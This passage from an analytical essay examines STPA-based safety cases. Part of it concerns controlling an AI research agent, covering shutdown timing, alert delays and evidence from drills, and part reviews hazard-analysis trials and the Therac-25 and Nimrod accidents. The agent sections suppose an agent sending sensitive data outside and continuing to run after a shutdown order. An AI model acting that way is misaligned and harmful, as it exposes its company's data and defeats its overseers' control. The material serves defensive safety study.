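| 3 | Claims that each loss is prevented | The company will not lose intellectual property without authorisation |
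| 4 | Argues that preventing the hazards behind a loss prevents the loss | The agent will not send sensitive data outside, and no other hazard behind this loss will occur |
| 5 | Argues that particular control actions prevent each hazard | The team can shut the deployment down |
| 6 | Identifies how each control action could be unsafe | The team shuts it down too late |
| 7 | Identifies the loss scenarios behind each unsafe control action | Commercial pressure and a lack of authority delay the team |
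| 8 | Gives evidence that mitigations are in place or that the system meets its safety requirements | Evidence that the team will act in time |

Steps 6 and 7 need rewording before they can support the steps above them. "The team might act too late" is a reason to doubt that the agent will be stopped, so the safety case has to claim that the team will not act too late. Leveson and Thomas similarly turn each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller. Their timing constraints include a time limit, so the constraint here would be "the team must shut the deployment down within N minutes of an alert".

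To choose N, the company has to compare two lengths of time:

time to raise the alert + time to decide + time for the order to take effect < time for a damaging amount of data to leave

Suppose a damaging amount of data takes ten minutes to leave, the alert takes two and the order takes one. The team has less than seven minutes to decide, and a dispute with research leaders could easily use up that time. If the data could leave in thirty seconds, even a team with full authority would be too late, and the argument would already fail at step 5. The author therefore has to show at step 5 that the control actions would be enough if everyone carried them out properly, which a list of everything that could go wrong with the shutdown would not show.

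### Evidence for the delayed shutdown

Mylius describes step 8 in general terms. For this scenario, the company might offer evidence such as:

| Cause of the delay | Evidence that the company has dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Research goals conflict with security rules | Unannounced drills in busy weeks, in which the team stopped important work within the limit |
| The team believes that closer monitoring is enough | A rule against continuing after an alert, and tests showing that staff know it |
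| Security staff cannot overrule research leaders | A signed policy that lets the person on duty stop the agent alone, and a check that their account has permission to do it |
| Decision-makers underestimate the damage | A threshold for shutdown that managers agreed before deployment, so that nobody weighs the cost during an incident |

The written policies are the weakest evidence here, because the company in Mylius's scenario already has a shutdown protocol and people override it. Drills and records of real alerts are better evidence of what the team would do, but a strong claim needs many of them. If the team met the limit in all of 20 drills, the true rate of late shutdowns could still be nearly 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that figure holds only if people behave in a drill as they would with a valuable project at stake.

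The author could close this scenario with good enough evidence on all four causes. The claim that the team will not be late would still depend on there being no other important reason for delay.

### Tables of contexts

A command is unsafe only in some contexts. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) proposed a systematic way to find them. Thomas, who later co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, identifies the variables in the controller's process model that matter to the command and lists their possible values. He then writes one table row for every combination of values and judges whether the command would be hazardous in that context. A second table covers what happens if the controller does not give the command.

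One of his examples is a valve in a nuclear power plant. The valve lets steam flow from a steam generator, where hot radioactive coolant boils clean water without mixing with it. Operators normally keep the valve open, but may need to close it after a rupture or leak. Thomas uses four variables:

- whether a tube in the steam generator has ruptured
- whether the pipe that feeds water to the generator is leaking
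- whether the main steam line is leaking
- whether the plant's other cooling systems are adequate

Each has two values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 contexts. If something has ruptured or is leaking and the other cooling is adequate, operators should close the valve, though after a tube rupture they should first bring down the pressure in the steam generator. But in seven of the 16 contexts, all with a rupture or leak and inadequate other cooling, closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous. An analyst who listed dangerous situations as they came to mind might not notice that operators may have no safe choice.

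A small table for the research agent could reveal the same kind of problem:

| Is the agent trying to send data out? | Is the agent partway through reorganising the company's files? | If the team shuts it down | If the team leaves it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Lost research time (L2) | Safe |
| No | Yes | Damaged files (L6) | Safe |
| Yes | No | Safe | Stolen data (L1) |
| Yes | Yes | Damaged files (L6) | Stolen data (L1) |

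The bottom row shows that the designers need a way to stop the agent midway through a job without damaging the files. It also shows another reason a team might hesitate, unrelated to commercial pressure.

This table covers every combination of its two variables, but it omits the case where a company runs several copies of the agent and shutting down one leaves the others working. Adding a third variable, whether there is one copy or several, would double the table to eight rows. The analyst could not have discovered the missing variable from the original four rows.

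The hazard list limits the table as well. Thomas derived the valve's variables from the plant's hazards and a description of the system, so an omission from either could carry over into the table. His verdicts also depend on the hazards. Closing the valve when nothing is leaking and the other cooling is adequate counts as hazardous only because "reactor shut down" is on the list.

A context table is therefore complete relative to a model. It covers every combination of the listed values of the listed variables, and the analyst judges each combination against the listed hazards. The table is still useful to a reviewer. Thomas recommends recording the reasons for calling a context safe as well as those for calling one hazardous, so a reviewer can question a case that the analyst considered and dismissed. He calls the procedure a "brute-force" approach that can take a long time when there are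 many variables, and proposes software to do part of the work.

### When the command is right and the outcome is wrong

Suppose the team orders a shutdown as soon as it gets the alert, but the order never reaches the servers, or it reaches them and the agent keeps running. The data still leaves, even though the team did everything right. STPA covers such cases, as with the oil on the lift's brake. But in Mylius's pattern, every loss scenario at step 7 belongs to an unsafe control action from step 6, so the pattern has no separate place for these cases.

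Mylius mentions them when explaining the method, and two of the four developed examples are of this kind. In one, the software correctly orders a reset of the agent's memory, but the reset fails. In the other, the software correctly asks a person to check some work, but the person wrongly approves it. Mylius classes both as unsafe control actions. This keeps them in the safety case, but it stretches the definition, and the four questions do not reliably lead to them. An analyst who asks when it would be unsafe to order a reset has no particular reason to think of a reset that fails.

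Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts loss scenarios by where the trouble arises between the controller and the process it controls. Applied to a late shutdown, his four classes are:

| Where the trouble is | How the shutdown comes too late |
|---|---|
| The controller | The alert arrives in time, but the team waits |
| The feedback to the controller | The alert arrives late |
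| The path of the command | The team gives the order in time, but it reaches the servers late |
| The controlled process | The order reaches the servers in time, but the agent keeps running for a while |

The scenario about commercial pressure belongs in the top row. The evidence for closing it covers only how long the team takes to decide, so the shutdown could still be late for any of the other three reasons. Thomas applies the four classes to each of the four ways a command can be unsafe, which gives 16 templates for every control action. Mylius cites this method as a way to improve coverage but does not work through it for the agent.

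Mylius's pattern would need only a small change to cover these cases. At step 6, the author could claim separately that the controller will give each control action safely and that the action will take effect when given. Scenarios about pressure and late alerts would go under the first claim, and scenarios about lost orders and unresponsive servers under the second.

Even if the alert arrived in time, the team ordered the shutdown at once and the agent stopped, the data could still have left by a route that needed a different safeguard. The problem would then be a command that nobody had put in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA can help find missing controls and feedback, and that the analysis can begin with an incomplete diagram. But they also say that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how a fire would spread.

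The four classes also don't supply the causes. An analyst who has written "the alert arrives late" still has to find out why it might. Thomas lists common causes, but his lists are open-ended (they end with "etc."), and he tells analysts to ask people who know the system.

### Whether the pattern shows that nothing is missing

Mylius says the pattern can be used to build confidence that a safety case "has not missed any causal factors" that could lead to a loss. *STPA & AI Control* (Mylius, 2025), a talk from the same year, similarly aims to help people who write safety cases be very confident that they have covered everything important.

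The argument is most convincing in the middle. For a command already in the diagram, the four questions cover every type of unsafe command, and Thomas's classes make it hard to overlook a whole part of the control loop. A company that used both could reasonably say it had searched thoroughly for causes of a late shutdown.

The analysis could not show that it had covered the causes of every loss. The list of losses depends on whom the analyst consulted, the hazards come from an assumed threat model, and the reasons for a late alert are limited to those the experts know. Hazards are defined as leading to losses, but that does not mean every loss begins with a listed hazard. An overlooked hazard could have its own commands and causes, which the analyst would have no reason to look for.

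If a company already knows which hazards worry it most, Mylius advises it to concentrate on preventing those rather than aim for full coverage. That may be the best use of limited time, but the resulting safety case could support only the claim that the chosen hazards will not occur, not the broader claim at step 1.

The paper also proposes using STPA to check an existing safety case, by testing whether the case covers each loss scenario. This seems a better use of the method, because finding one missing cause improves the safety case even if others remain.

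### When the system changes

Mylius's other argument for the pattern is traceability. Each unsafe control action links to the hazards it can cause, and each hazard links to losses. The safety case has the same structure, so its authors can follow the links to find the claims that a change affects.

Suppose a drill shows that a shutdown takes an hour instead of a few minutes. Mylius links a delayed shutdown to 12 hazards, so the company would know to review its claims about all 12. Without the links, someone would have to reread the whole document and work out where it relied on a quick shutdown.

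*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes software that stores losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios as linked objects in Python code. Engineers can keep the analysis under version control next to the system's code, so a change to one can prompt a review of the other.

The links help only with what the analysts have recorded. If a developer connects the agent to the company's email system, someone has to notice the connection and add it to the diagram before anyone asks the four questions about it. Until then, every link in the safety case may be correct, but only for the system as it was before the change.

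### Cost, judgement and the missing comparison

Companies might object that STPA takes too much time. Mylius replies that the effort should be proportionate to the harm, and that fixing a problem late in development costs far more than fixing it early. A company could start with the losses it cares about most and reuse parts of the analysis for other products, but it would still need a detailed control structure. Mylius also cites a small pilot at Google as a sign that the cost can be modest.

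AI models could do some of the work, since STPA breaks the search into small, well-defined tasks. But Mylius notes that Graydon and Lehman examined proposals to use language models in safety arguments and concluded that such uses should be considered experimental until research shows they are valid. In this example, a company that does not trust its agent also could hardly rely on the same model to list the ways the agent might cause harm.

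Another objection is that the results depend on the analyst's judgement. Mylius answers that there is little data on the risks of advanced AI and that the harm could be severe, so expert judgement may be the best available method. Statistical methods can fail for events that have never happened. This is a good reason not to insist on probabilities, but it does not address whether two analysts would produce the same list of causes, which matters more to a reviewer who wants to know what is missing. Thomas says his newer method makes results depend less on who does the analysis, but he gives no figures.

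Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, but nobody tested this by giving the same system to two teams, one using STPA and the other using the workshops and expert discussions that AI companies rely on now. Mylius says the analysis made explicit several factors that would strengthen the safety case by Korbak and colleagues, but acknowledges that their sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. Thomas reports that his scenario method found overlooked causes in every project where people tried it over eight years. That is encouraging, but it also means that the earlier analyses missed something each time, and it doesn't show how much the new method missed.

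Mylius recommends a pilot inside an AI company. One or two people would apply STPA to a single threat model, compare the results with the hazards already found with existing techniques, and track the cost. Because the STPA team would go second, the company would need a way to distinguish the method's contribution from what any fresh team might have noticed in the same time.

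## A train door controller, and trials of how much hazard analysis finds

Engineers often use more than one method of hazard analysis on the same system, and the safety case has to combine the results. In *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, Gleirscher and Carlan (2017) showed one way to do this for a simplified train door controller. They thought many safety cases are too abstract. For example, an author may cite a whole fault tree as one piece of evidence and leave the reader to work out which design change deals with which cause. In their pattern, each cause has its own branch, which ends in a design change and evidence that the change works.

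The controller operates a single door and has to meet four safety requirements:

- The door stays locked while the train is moving.
- The train cannot move while the door is unlocked.
- The door does not harm anyone in the doorway.
- People can open the door by hand in an emergency once the train has stopped.

Gleirscher and Carlan analysed the controller with fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to its causes, and with FMEA, which traces the effects of a failing part. The fault trees start from "train departs with open doors" and "door remains closed in case of emergency". The FMEA adds two failure modes: the controller calculates the wrong door position, and the door motor's drive circuit loses power.

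Neither event comes from the third requirement, so no fault tree in the example covers a door that closes on a passenger. The example is only an illustration, but a reader who saw just the finished diagram would have no reason to notice the gap.

### From a cause to a design change

In a fault tree, a minimal cut set is a group of faults that together cause the event at the top, where every fault in the group is needed. For "train departs with open doors", Gleirscher and Carlan trace one cut set in which both the optical encoder, which tracks the door's position, and the additional infrared sensors are faulty. They propose installing more robust sensors.

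They also trace one failure mode, in which the controller calculates the wrong door position. The design addresses it with the same robust sensors and with fault detection that lets the controller identify inconsistent data. Engineers also check the wiring and sensors when they assemble the system. For each design change, the safety case includes claims that engineers identified the right requirement, made the change and verified it.

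Gleirscher and Carlan also give a version of the pattern for STPA, though they do not apply it to the doors. The three methods produce arguments of different shapes:

| Method | Starting point | What the author claims | What the argument can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | An unwanted event | Engineers eliminated the likeliest routes to it, or made them rare enough | Routes that the analysts judged improbable |
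| FMEA | A part's failure mode | Design changes or checks deal with it | Failure modes that the analysts ranked low |
| STPA | An accident | Engineers dealt with every unsafe control action and hazard behind it | Commands missing from the control diagram |

A reviewer of the fault tree branch should check whether the two faults are independent. If they are, and the encoder and the infrared sensors each fail on one trip in 1,000, both fail on one trip in a million. An installer who wires both wrongly would make the combination far more likely. Gleirscher and Carlan leave out such common causes for simplicity and note that variants of both methods can cover them. The wiring check in the FMEA branch might catch the installer's mistake.

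The FMEA branch has a different weakness. The analyst shows that a wrong door position could let the train depart with its doors open, but not that every such departure begins with a listed failure. Gleirscher and Carlan acknowledge that their argument reverses the direction of FMEA, but it still lacks a claim that the listed failures account for all such departures.

Ranking creates another gap, because an author who argues only about the most likely routes must also show that the combined probability of the rest is low. STPA analysts sometimes rank their results too. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) covers electric vertical take-off aircraft in British airspace. The analysts identified 317 unsafe control actions but looked for causes of only the 110 with the highest priority. They found 377 causal factors for those and did no causal analysis of the other 207.

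### Complete in both directions

Gleirscher and Carlan call their argument "complete in the sense of capturing both causal reasoning directions" because they used both fault trees and FMEA. Using both also lets analysts check one analysis against the other. If the FMEA shows that a loss of power leaves the door open and that the train can still depart, that loss of power should appear in the fault tree for "train departs with open doors". If it does not, the tree has a gap.

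However, both directions can miss the same hazard. Suppose a train stops at a platform that is too short for it. Every part works, and the controller opens the door on request. A passenger in the last carriage steps out and falls onto the track. FMEA has no failed part to start from, and the fault trees have no matching top event. An STPA analyst would ask when "open the door" is unsafe and might think of short platforms, but only if they considered where the train is as well as whether it is moving.

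The two directions can also look more independent than they are. Both branches of the train door example rely on robust sensors. If those sensors are unreliable in heavy snow, the fault tree branch loses its only design change and the FMEA branch loses one of its two.

Gleirscher and Carlan do not claim to have found every hazard. They leave the adequacy of the evidence outside their scope and assume that analysts did the hazard analysis properly. They do claim that the pattern reduces confirmation bias, because analysts first try to show that hazards exist, before anyone argues that the system is safe. This partly answers Leveson's objection to safety cases, although the same engineers may still decide which causes rank low enough to drop.

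Gleirscher and Carlan tried an early version of the pattern in a course with 18 master's students. Working in groups of three, the students analysed a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision warning system, then wrote safety arguments after a tutorial on the pattern. Four of the six groups could use it directly.

Six groups are too few to estimate reliably how many others could do the same. Four successes out of six give a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 96% for the true success rate. The trial had no comparison groups working without the pattern, and it tested whether students could apply the pattern, not whether their arguments had fewer gaps. In a later survey, Gleirscher and Kugele found a lack of research on how such patterns improve safety claims.

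### A controlled experiment with 21 students

The pattern can only organise what the analysts find, so it matters how much they find with each method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested this at the University of Stuttgart on the same three kinds of system. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system. For each method, a group had two hours of training and two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

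| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Median share of the categories of requirement | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

In the first row, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", each percentage is a share of the requirements that the groups reported with all three methods combined, so the three averages add up to 100%. Recall usually means the share of everything there is to find, but these percentages would be the same if every group had missed half of the requirements. The results also do not show how many requirements two methods had in common.

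On these averages, STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so most of its advantage over FMEA might have disappeared if everyone had worked for the same time. Its advantage over fault trees is much larger than the extra time would explain.

The second row is harder to interpret. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their categories partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may favour STPA. STPA still did not cover every category. If the total counts only categories that at least one method covered, fault trees or FMEA covered some that STPA missed, which is a good reason to use more than one method.

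The experiment is more independent than most, since the developers of STPA did not run it, but it produced only nine lists, three for each method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that the differences in the first row are statistically significant. However, the usual test assumes that the results are independent, and these are not, because the shares for each system must add up to 100%. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and the methods might have ranked differently if experts had used them.

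### The aviation regulators' evaluation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a larger exercise with experts. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how about 20 specialists learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems. The specialists came from the FAA, the European and Brazilian regulators, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. Regulators had already approved these systems, which other engineers had analysed with standard methods.

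One of the systems protects against an engine that is stuck at high thrust. If this happens while the aircraft is on the ground, software shuts the engine down. The same command in flight could be disastrous. vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, list three design flaws that could make software shut down both engines:

- Two failures combine in an unexpected way.
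- A single failure affects several software systems.
- Three systems interact without any failure when a pilot moves the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

A separate team collected records of in-service events. Thrust protection software had shut down both engines of an aircraft in 2016 and again in 2018, and Van Houdt and Thomas say the causes exactly matched the flaws that STPA had identified. After the 2018 event, the aircraft was stuck on the runway and maintenance staff could not find the problem, because no component had failed. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, an STPA of a similar system had already found the same flaws in 2014, so the match cannot be due to hindsight.

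This is good evidence that STPA can find serious flaws that other methods overlook, but it does not show what share of such flaws STPA finds. Two successes in two independent tests would be consistent with a method that misses more than three-quarters of flaws of this kind, and these two events were not fully independent because both came from the same sort of software.

Most of the evaluation's published results are survey answers rather than counts of hazards. All the participants said that STPA provides value beyond current practice, and 69% thought it would catch the Boeing 737 MAX's automation and human factors problems more reliably. The percentages are consistent with a group of 16 respondents. No comparison group spent the same time learning another method, so the survey cannot separate the benefit of STPA from the benefit of a fresh look by trained people. Thomas also co-wrote the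 STPA handbook, so he knows the method well but is not an independent author.

### Comparisons from industry

In an appendix, Thomas and Van Houdt summarise 60 evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation. A few compare it directly with other methods:

| Who and what | How they compared the methods | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce, an engine control system (2014) | Used STPA after standard analysis, independent reviews and two years of flight tests | STPA identified 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour |
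| MIT and the US Air Force, an unmanned aircraft that detects and avoids others (2017) | Gave STPA and functional hazard analysis to separate expert teams | Functional hazard analysis missed most of the ways in which controllers could fail to coordinate |
| MIT, a cooling system (2020) | Gave STPA, fault trees and FMEA to separate expert teams | Only STPA found the design flaws behind later incidents |

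The Rolls-Royce result is impressive because engineers took several of the 30 causes seriously enough to make late design changes. But STPA came after the standard methods, so a second look by any method may have found some of these causes. The summary also gives no count of the causes that the standard methods had found and STPA would have missed.

The unmanned aircraft study avoided that problem by using separate teams. Some analysts used functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when each function of an aircraft fails. They covered none of the scenarios in five of the nine categories of unsafe coordination, and those five held about 45% of the known scenarios. The other four categories held the remaining 55%, and the analysts found 45% of the scenarios that STPA had identified there. Overall, they found about 0.55 × 0.45, or roughly 25%. Because the comparison uses STPA's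 findings as its standard, it cannot measure what STPA missed.

The cooling system study had the best design of the three because it checked the teams' results against real incidents, which were independent of the methods and unknown to the teams beforehand. However, the study covered only one system, and incidents reveal only flaws that have already caused trouble. If all three teams missed a hazard that had not yet led to an incident, the study would not have counted it as a miss.

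The selection of studies may also favour STPA. Most of the 60 are talks from an annual workshop for people interested in the method, and a company that tried it and found nothing new would have less reason to give a talk. MIT, where Leveson and Thomas developed STPA, ran two of the three comparisons in the table. Results on speed also differ. L3Harris, a defence company, found relevant hazards six times faster with STPA than with standard techniques, whereas the Stuttgart students took longest with STPA. Experience and the choice of system could both explain the difference.

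Google tried STPA outside aviation. Mylius reports that two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in one of Google's services. Google estimated that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This estimate is retrospective, and calculating the share of incidents STPA would have prevented also requires the number it would not have prevented.

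Rismani and colleagues note that little empirical work exists on analysing hazards at the level of a whole AI system. They applied STPA to a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automated insulin pump and software that generates images from text. They wanted to know whether the method could be adapted to AI and what it would offer analysts, questions that come before how many hazards it finds.

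### When the method gets the blame

A poor result may come from the method or from the people using it. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a project with disappointing first results. The team used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the activities that the J3307 standard requires. It had no formal training, no experienced person to guide the work and no plan for reviews. Thomas and Van Houdt similarly say that an STPA team needs a facilitator, who typically has years of experience leading large projects.

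This could mean that the Stuttgart experiment underestimated STPA, since its students had two hours of training. But if supporters attribute every bad result to poor execution, no trial could count against the method. A fair trial would set the standard for good execution before anyone saw the results, and apply an equally strict standard to the other methods.

The audit is also a warning for safety case reviewers. *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024), a set of NASA slides, calls hazard analysis "a guided human enumeration". A reviewer can learn what guidance was used from the name of the method, but also needs to know who took part, what training they had and which steps they completed.

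### Estimating what two teams both missed

A trial can count missed hazards directly only if someone already has a complete list. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the lake's fish. Two teams that analyse the same system separately can use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many hazards they missed.

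Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards, its 30 hazards imply a total of 50:

estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different hazards, so they missed an estimated four. This estimate is sensitive to someone's judgment about which hazards count as the same. For example, one team may write "train departs with open doors" and the other "door opens while the train is moving". If a stricter reader matched only 20 hazards, the estimated total would rise to 60, of which the teams would have found 50 and missed ten.

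The calculation also assumes that the first team's hazards are no easier for the second team to find than the rest. That is rarely true, because some hazards are obvious to everyone. Consider a system with 100 hazards:

| | Number of hazards | Each team's chance of finding each one | Average found by each team | Average found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious hazards | 40 | 90% | 36 | 32.4 |
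| Subtle hazards | 60 | 10% | 6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100 | | 42 | 33 |

The formula gives (42 × 42) ÷ 33, or about 53 hazards. The teams have found 51 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about two, when they have missed 49. The estimate is too low even if the teams never speak to each other, because both find the obvious hazards and overlook most of the subtle ones. If neither team knows anything about short platforms, the hazards of short platforms do not affect the estimate.

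Using a different method for each team might reduce these shared blind spots, but it can also make the estimate too high. Fault trees and STPA direct analysts towards different kinds of cause. If the teams find 40 and 30 hazards with only five in common, the formula gives a total of 240. Many of those hazards may not exist, because the overlap could be small only because the teams were looking for different things.

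A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete, but a high one is a reason to keep looking. Such an estimate requires knowing how many items two lists share, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner do not report. They did publish their data, so another researcher could try to match the requirements that different groups wrote for the same system.

Language models could produce extra lists with little effort, but two runs of the same model are likely to miss the same hazards. If each run lists 40 hazards and 38 appear in both, the formula gives about 42, which is also the number of distinct hazards the two runs found. The list would look complete even if both runs had missed dozens of hazards. A better test would be to give the model a system with known incidents, as in the cooling system study, and count how many of the causes it finds. The incidents would have to be unpublished,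 since the model's training data might include published ones.

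## Therac-25 and Nimrod: accidents that a hazard analysis did not prevent

After an accident, investigators can sometimes identify which claim in a hazard analysis was false. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Engineers had analysed its hazards before the accidents but left out a whole class of causes. Nimrod XV230 was a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its analysts had already listed the fire hazard and wrongly accepted it.

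### One machine, two kinds of beam

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records. Leveson, whose accident model later led to STPA, notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

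For shallow tumours, the Therac-25 directs electrons at the patient, and magnets spread them to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, a beam with about 100 times the current hits a target and produces X-rays, which pass through a filter that evens out the beam and absorbs much of it. A turntable moves the equipment for each mode into place. If the stronger beam comes on when the filter is out of position, the patient gets a huge overdose.

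The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against such mistakes. In the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and left out some of the hardware protection. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from code for an even older machine.

### A fault tree without programming errors

AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety in March 1983, using a fault tree. Leveson and Turner quote three assumptions from the final report, which amount to the following:

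- Testing has reduced programming errors, and the analysis does not include any that remain.
- Software does not wear out.
- The computer makes mistakes only because of faulty hardware or random disturbances, such as electromagnetic noise.

The tree did contain boxes for computer failures. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ (one in 100 billion) and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ (one in 250 million), without justifying either number.

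AECL left programming errors out of its numbers, although both labels seem to cover every reason the computer might choose wrongly. If those errors had a one in 100,000 chance of making the computer choose the wrong mode, the total probability would be about 2,500 times the number in the box. The fact that software does not wear out does not justify leaving them out, because a programming error is present from the first day.

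The software had such errors. It ran several tasks at once, and these read and changed the same stored values without proper coordination. This can produce a race condition, in which the result depends on which task runs first. For example, one task might read a setting just before another changes it, then prepare the machine for the old setting. Leveson and Turner say race conditions played an important part in the accidents. AECL had also made data entry quicker after operators complained that it took too long, and this change was a factor in several of the accidents.

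Computing Cases' *System Safety* reports that the analysts assumed the software's design was sound because much of the code came from earlier machines that had run for years without detectable errors. But the Therac-20 had related software problems, which nobody recognised until after the Therac-25 accidents because its hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries. Its record was therefore good evidence of the software's safety only on a machine with those interlocks.

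A reviewer in 1983 could have found the gap without knowing about any particular bug, by asking three questions:

- Where does the tree include programming errors?
- What evidence supports a probability of 10⁻¹¹?
- What will stop the beam if the computer is wrong?

The answer to the first question was in AECL's assumptions. On the second, AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, meaning hours of use. Even with no failures, 2,700 hours would show only that the failure rate was below about one per 900 hours, at 95% confidence. If 10⁻¹¹ was also an hourly rate, demonstrating it would take about 34 million years of use without failure. The third question is probably the most useful, because the Therac-20 already provided an answer.

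Adding a box for programming errors would still have left the Therac-25 fault tree incomplete. Leveson and Turner say most computer-related accidents involve software requirements that omit or mishandle some situation, rather than coding mistakes. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander was a later example.

### The wrong repair

In July 1985, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped during a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator followed standard procedure and pressed the key to proceed, and the machine paused five times in all. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

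AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, and redesigned the system so that one faulty switch could no longer mislead the computer. AECL said its analysis indicated an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude". It also told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

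These statements are hard to reconcile. If the switch accounted for 90% of the risk, making it perfect would reduce the total risk by only a factor of ten. A reduction by a factor of 100,000 would be possible only if the switch accounted for at least 99.999% of the risk. AECL may have meant only the risk from the switch, but then its figure did not cover the rest of the machine. Leveson and Turner think that software, not the switch, probably caused the Hamilton overdose.

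AECL modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, that September. In December the machine overdosed a patient. When the hospital wrote to ask whether this was possible, AECL replied that it was not and that there had been no other incidents. AECL gave a similar answer after an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put its machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the machine overdosed another patient, and this time an investigation found a software fault.

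AECL eventually did a second safety analysis that included software. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, this analysis used one failure rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, for all software events. A single rate is hard to defend because it treats every kind of software error as equally likely. But if the 1983 probabilities were also hourly rates, the new figure was 25,000 times the old one for a wrong mode and ten million times for a wrong energy.

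AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant found no way for the code to go wrong in beam scanning or energy selection, but that code was too complex to inspect with much confidence in the time available. AECL decided to add interlocks for both functions that work independently of the computer.

### A fire hazard marked "Open"

Nimrod XV230 was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, the first of its type to enter service with the Royal Air Force, in 1969. After the accident, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, whose report was *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he concluded that fuel had collected in a compartment beside a fuel tank and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling.

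Aircraft designers had introduced the danger in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system to an additional air-conditioning unit in about 1979, and made the refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. An accident in any one year was not necessarily likely, but by then the aircraft had a source of fuel and something to ignite it in the same compartment.

The Nimrod's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, was a chance to notice this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE Systems listed the fire risk from the duct as hazard H73, but did not assess it properly. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups, so between 40% and just under 70% of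 the hazards still needed work.

Many of these entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them.

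Small doubts about many hazards add up. If 40 hazards are open and each has an independent 2% chance of being serious and uncontrolled, there is about a 55% chance that at least one of them is.

The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable". According to a press report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Air Commodore George Baber, who led the team, told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable". He admitted that the grade should have been higher and that the hazard had warranted further action. Safety engineers commonly rate a risk by combining its severity with its probability, so even a catastrophe can be rated tolerable if they judge it improbable enough.

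Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But by 2004 the permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about 15 years, so about half of that record came from flying without it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports his more general point that an analysis of past incidents alone could have made the space shuttle Challenger look safe the day before it was destroyed.

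Questions that would have exposed the problem did not require much knowledge of aircraft:

- How many hazards are still open, and which of them could destroy the aircraft?
- What evidence shows that a fire in this compartment is improbable?
- Has anything happened since the last assessment that casts doubt on it?

BAE Systems' own reports contained the answer to the first question. The evidence for answering the second was weak because nobody had monitored the trend in fuel leaks or analysed the history of duct failures. The third question became urgent in November 2004, when a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave said the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

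### Where each argument failed

Both analyses supported a conclusion about safety with claims about a list, but a different kind of claim was false in each:

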